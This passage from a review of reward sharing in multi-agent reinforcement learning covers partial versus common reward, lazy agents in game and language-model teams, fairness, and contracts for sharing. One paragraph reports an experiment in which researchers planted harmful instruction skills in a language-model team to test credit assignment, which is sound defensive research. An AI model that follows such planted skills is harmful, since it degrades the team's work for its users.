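In both games, these new groups did best at s*, not under common reward. Once an agent gives others' rewards enough weight to prefer cooperating, more sharing helps little and makes its reward signal noisier.

A simple calculation shows how much noisier. Suppose the agents' rewards vary independently and by the same amount. The fraction of the variation in an agent's signal that comes from other agents' rewards is then

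(n − 1)w² / (1 + (n − 1)w²).

If seven agents' rewards vary independently and by the same amount, the other six agents' rewards account for 27% of the variation in each agent's training reward at a weight of 0.25, 60% at 0.5 and 86% under common reward. In a real game, some of that variation is useful because the agent's actions affect the others' rewards. But the agent has to separate its own effect from the effects of the others' actions.

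Under a common reward, some agents end up contributing very little because they haven't learned to help. If an agent's teammates are already doing well, it receives rewards whether it works or not, and its clumsy early attempts may even get in their way, so it may never discover that it could help. Guo and colleagues describe this lazy agent problem as agents benefiting from others' efforts without contributing themselves. Unlike a free rider, however, a lazy agent doesn't gain by holding back useful work, because it loses reward along with everyone else.

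Doing nothing can sometimes be the right choice, though. In Commons Harvest, seven agents under common reward collected less in total than a single agent trained alone. Willis and colleagues point out that all seven would have been better off if one had followed the lone agent's policy while the other six waited in an empty corner.

An agent's own reward is also a poor sign of laziness. In Clean Up, one agent trained with reward exchange became a full-time cleaner. It picked no apples, so its own reward was zero, but the others depended on its work and it received a share of the reward for every apple they picked.

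### Different games need different amounts

Guo and colleagues trained agents at five weights in each of their games, including versions of Clean Up and Commons Harvest. The table gives the returns and standard deviations for four of them.

| Game | Agents | w = 0 | w = 0.25 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.75 | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up | 7 | 0 ± 0 | 1260 ± 87 | 1780 ± 340 | 1310 ± 410 | 970 ± 90 |
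| Commons Harvest (open map) | 7 | 67 ± 0 | 70 ± 1 | 283 ± 42 | 393 ± 21 | 420 ± 35 |
| Gift Refinement | 5 | 105 ± 0 | 184 ± 27 | 299 ± 25 | 342 ± 65 | 505 ± 18 |
| Coop Mining | 6 | 446 ± 49 | 727 ± 9 | 741 ± 7 | 729 ± 17 | 726 ± 9 |

Clean Up provides the best evidence for partial sharing. The return at a weight of 0.5 was 84% higher than under common reward, and even a weight of 0.25 beat common reward by about three standard deviations. The best weight is much less certain. The returns at 0.5 and 0.75 differ by 470, but their standard deviations are 340 and 410, and Guo and colleagues don't say how many runs they averaged. Still, a weight of 0.5 among seven agents corresponds to s = 0.25, which is at the lower end of the range Willis and colleagues estimated.

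Selfish agents earned nothing in this version of Clean Up. Apples grow only if at least three agents clean, so an agent that cleans alone gets no reward for it. The selfish agents in Willis and colleagues' experiment did clean, but they started from a policy that had learned to clean in a one-player game.

Gift Refinement is the main counterexample. Agents collect tokens, each worth 1 to the agent that consumes it. A token given away becomes three, and the recipient can give those away to turn them into nine. Under individual reward, agents gave away almost nothing. The return rose with every increase in sharing and was 48% higher under common reward than at a weight of 0.75.

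Guo and colleagues attribute this to a strong incentive to free ride, but the payoffs alone don't explain it. A giver loses 1 and the recipient gains 3, so a weight above 1/3 should be enough to make giving worthwhile. The advantage of giving is probably too small at first. At a weight of 0.5, giving a token away is worth 1.5 times as much to an agent as consuming it, compared with three times under common reward. Finding a recipient takes time, and the reward arrives only when the recipient consumes the tokens, so the agent may not learn from the smaller advantage.

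Agents in Coop Mining need to share hardly any of their reward. An agent can mine iron alone for a reward of 1, or mine gold with one to three others for a reward of 8 each if they all strike within three steps. A selfish agent with a willing partner already prefers gold, so the agents mostly have to learn to coordinate. A sharing weight of 0.25 raised the return by 63%, and sharing more made almost no difference.

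For Commons Harvest on an open map, Guo and colleagues conclude that agents need common reward. They choose the lowest weight that achieves at least 95% of the best return, and a weight of 0.75 achieved 94%. That gap is smaller than the standard deviations, so 0.75 may be just as good. Willis and colleagues found that a weight of 0.4 was enough in their version of the game, so a designer can't safely copy the value from one version to another.

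### When agents' interests already agree

If helping the team is also the best way for an agent to earn its own reward, sharing rewards has a drawback and no benefit. *Scaling up Energy-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Mission-Oriented Drone Networks* (Li and Li, 2026) simulated drones that have to finish a set of tasks, such as inspecting wind turbines, and return to base before their batteries run out. Under individual reward, a drone was rewarded for the progress its own action made on the tasks, plus a bonus for remaining battery once the mission was complete. This scheme is close to a difference reward. Under shared reward, every drone received the same amount.

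On a 5-by-5 grid with two to ten drones, individual and shared rewards led to similar success rates, though drones with individual rewards finished in fewer steps. On an 8-by-8 grid with 26 drones, those with individual rewards still succeeded almost every time, while the success rate under shared rewards fell sharply.

Li and Li blame credit assignment, which fits the calculation above. With 26 agents under common reward, about 96% of the variation in a drone's signal would come from the others. But the grid and the team grew together, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more agents from the effect of longer distances.

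### Who ends up with the rewards

Common reward encourages agents to increase their total reward, even if they divide the work and the gains unevenly. In *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*, Kim and Sycara (2025) trained four agents in Clean Up on their average reward. One agent learned to take most of the apples while another mainly cleaned.

Whether this is unfair depends on whether agents actually hand over their rewards. If they do, they all end up with the same amount at s = 1/n. If the average is only a training signal, the cleaner ends up with hardly any apples. Kim and Sycara treat it as a training signal and count only the rewards that agents collect themselves.

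One method calculates two adjustments to an agent's policy, one that would raise its own return and one that would raise the group's average. If the two are compatible, the method blends them. If they conflict, it uses the adjustment for whichever return is currently lower, after removing the part that would reduce the other. So an agent that earns less than average pursues its own reward, but without lowering the group's average.

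In Clean Up, this produced about the same average return as training on the group's average, but distributed it much more equally. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone receives the same, fell from 0.558 to 0.223. Blending the two directions without handling conflicts specially lowered it to 0.266, so most of the improvement came from giving agents both objectives. These figures are averages over only four runs.

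In *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*, Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026) also combine an individual and a collective reward, but they derive the collective part from recorded play rather than from other agents' rewards. They ranked 500 recordings of random play by how well the group withstood a sudden loss of apples, then fitted a reward function that scores the better recordings higher. Its inputs include the number of apples left and how close each agent is to one.

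In a small version of Commons Harvest with four agents, groups trained on this mixture ate the last apple in 6 of 50 episodes, compared with 25 of 50 under individual reward, and ate more apples overall. Some of the other reward functions that Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues tried made agents so cautious that they preserved the apples but ate few. The researchers chose this mixture from 27 combinations in a smaller two-agent game, partly because it avoided that problem.

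### Lazy agents in teams of language models

Teams of language models often learn from a single reward for the final answer. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists several methods that give every agent the same team reward, and notes that one of them does not directly address free riding. Many of these methods build on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which a model attempts the same problem several times and training reinforces the attempts that score above average. When a team makes the attempts, every message in a successful attempt gets credit, whether or not it helped.

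Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, found a lazy agent in a team of two that solves maths problems. One agent plans and monitors progress, and the other reasons step by step. After training, the reasoning agent often returned a blank or repeated what the planner had written. To measure each agent's influence, the researchers blocked the model's attention to one message at a time and recorded how much this changed the next message. Both agents had substantial influence before training, but the reasoning agent's influence was smaller afterwards.

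The team scored 75.0% on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, before training and 74.4% afterwards, a difference of three problems. A prompt that discouraged trivial replies raised the score to 75.6%, and a new training method raised it to 78.4%. Laziness therefore left the team only slightly worse than before training, but it prevented most of the improvement that training could have produced.

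Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the laziness to the way the training formula divides an attempt's credit by its number of turns, rather than to the shared reward itself. Each turn of a successful two-turn conversation therefore counts twice as much as each turn of a successful four-turn one. Conversations with a lazy agent tend to be shorter, so training favours them. (By the same arithmetic, each turn of a short failure should be penalised more, although the paper claims the opposite.) Dropping the division reduced the laziness but didn't eliminate it. The new method also gives each step credit for its influence on the next one, and rewards the reasoning agent for starting again when its earlier work has misled it.

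A shared reward doesn't always produce lazy agents. In *s³*, Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) trained teams of four copies of a small language model that work at the same time and message each other whenever they choose. The team earns a reward if at least one agent finds the answer, minus up to a quarter for the text that all of them generate. Eight separate teams attempt each problem, and every agent in a team gets the same credit, based on how its team did compared with the other seven. Credit for habits that successful and failed teams share then cancels out.

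In one task, each agent had one number and the team had to list all the numbers in order. With eight agents, twice as many as in training, these teams solved over 25 times as many problems as the strongest alternative. In another task, each agent searched its own copy of a maze for an exit. Agents that communicated repeated almost 50% less of one another's work and succeeded up to 9.4 percentage points more often than the same number of agents searching independently. Training each agent on its own success undermined cooperation, because sending a message has a downside for the sender and helps only the others.

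Differences between the two studies may explain why only one found lazy agents. In both, the agents share one set of weights, but Zhang and colleagues gave theirs fixed roles, so the model could learn to be lazy in just one role. Jha and colleagues assigned no roles and gave the agents random names, so any lazy habit would affect the whole team. The team also fails the number task if even one agent stays silent.

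Comparing attempts can also help identify which agent caused a result. *Which Agent's Skill Should Change?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers planted harmful skills, written as instructions, in a team of language models. A method that judged each attempt separately credited a harmful skill whenever the team succeeded despite it, and the team ended up performing worse than it had at the start. A method that compared several attempts at the same question, agent by agent, identified every planted skill as harmful.

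Agents with different roles can also have very different typical rewards, so comparing every agent's reward with one team average can make training unstable. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), another survey, describes a method that addresses this problem and stayed stable where standard GRPO with several agents did not.

Difference rewards would be a more direct solution, but they require generating long texts again to work out what would have happened without an agent. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) proposes estimates that take less computation and often need only the text the team has already produced.

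### Who decides how much to share

In all of these experiments, a designer chose the reward rule for all the agents. If the agents belong to different owners, each owner can decide separately, and an agent gains little by being the only one to share.

An agent gives weight to another agent's reward only if it receives a share of it. Suppose one of five agents gives away 60% of its reward, split equally among the others, who give nothing. It keeps 40% of whatever it earns, so it ranks its options as before and is no more cooperative. The other four each receive 15% of its reward, which gives them a slight interest in its success. Unless this leads them to help it a great deal, the agent ends up with less reward than if it had shared nothing.

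*The Sharer's Dilemma in Collective Adaptive Systems of Self-Interested Agents* (Belzner, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) simulated markets with 10, 50 or 100 producers, some of which could choose how much of their reward to give to the others. The group earned more in total when more producers could share. But those that never shared earned more than those that did, so each producer had an incentive to leave the sharing to others. The simulation covered a single decision, so producers could not respond later to those that had refused to share.

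Voluntary gifts don't easily solve this problem. In *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lupu and Precup (2020) let ten agents in a version of Commons Harvest give rewards to others nearby. When gifts came out of the giver's own reward, the group avoided the period of overharvesting that other groups went through, but by the end of training the agents had almost stopped giving. Part of the benefit came from zapping, which removed an agent from the game for 25 steps and left fewer agents to pick apples. The agents learned to aim well early on, probably because zapping a neighbour saved them from giving it a reward during random exploration. When Lupu and Precup disabled both gifts and zapping after training, the agents overharvested.

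Binding agreements are more promising in theory. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) lets agents agree in advance to transfer rewards under specified conditions. It proves that if agents can observe everything and have a rich enough choice of contracts, they do what is best for the group in every subgame-perfect equilibrium (one in which no agent would want to deviate at any point in the game). *Learning to Participate through Trading of Reward Shares* (Schmid, Kölle and Matheis, 2023) lets agents buy shares in one another's future rewards, which led independently trained agents to cooperate more in social dilemmas.

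To exchange rewards, agents only have to commit to a fixed percentage, whereas a contract may have to specify payments for many situations. Willis and colleagues suggest that fishing nations could exchange part of their profits, so that each would gain from healthy stocks in the others' waters. The agreement would have to be binding, because each nation would do best by keeping all of its own profits while collecting its share of the others'.
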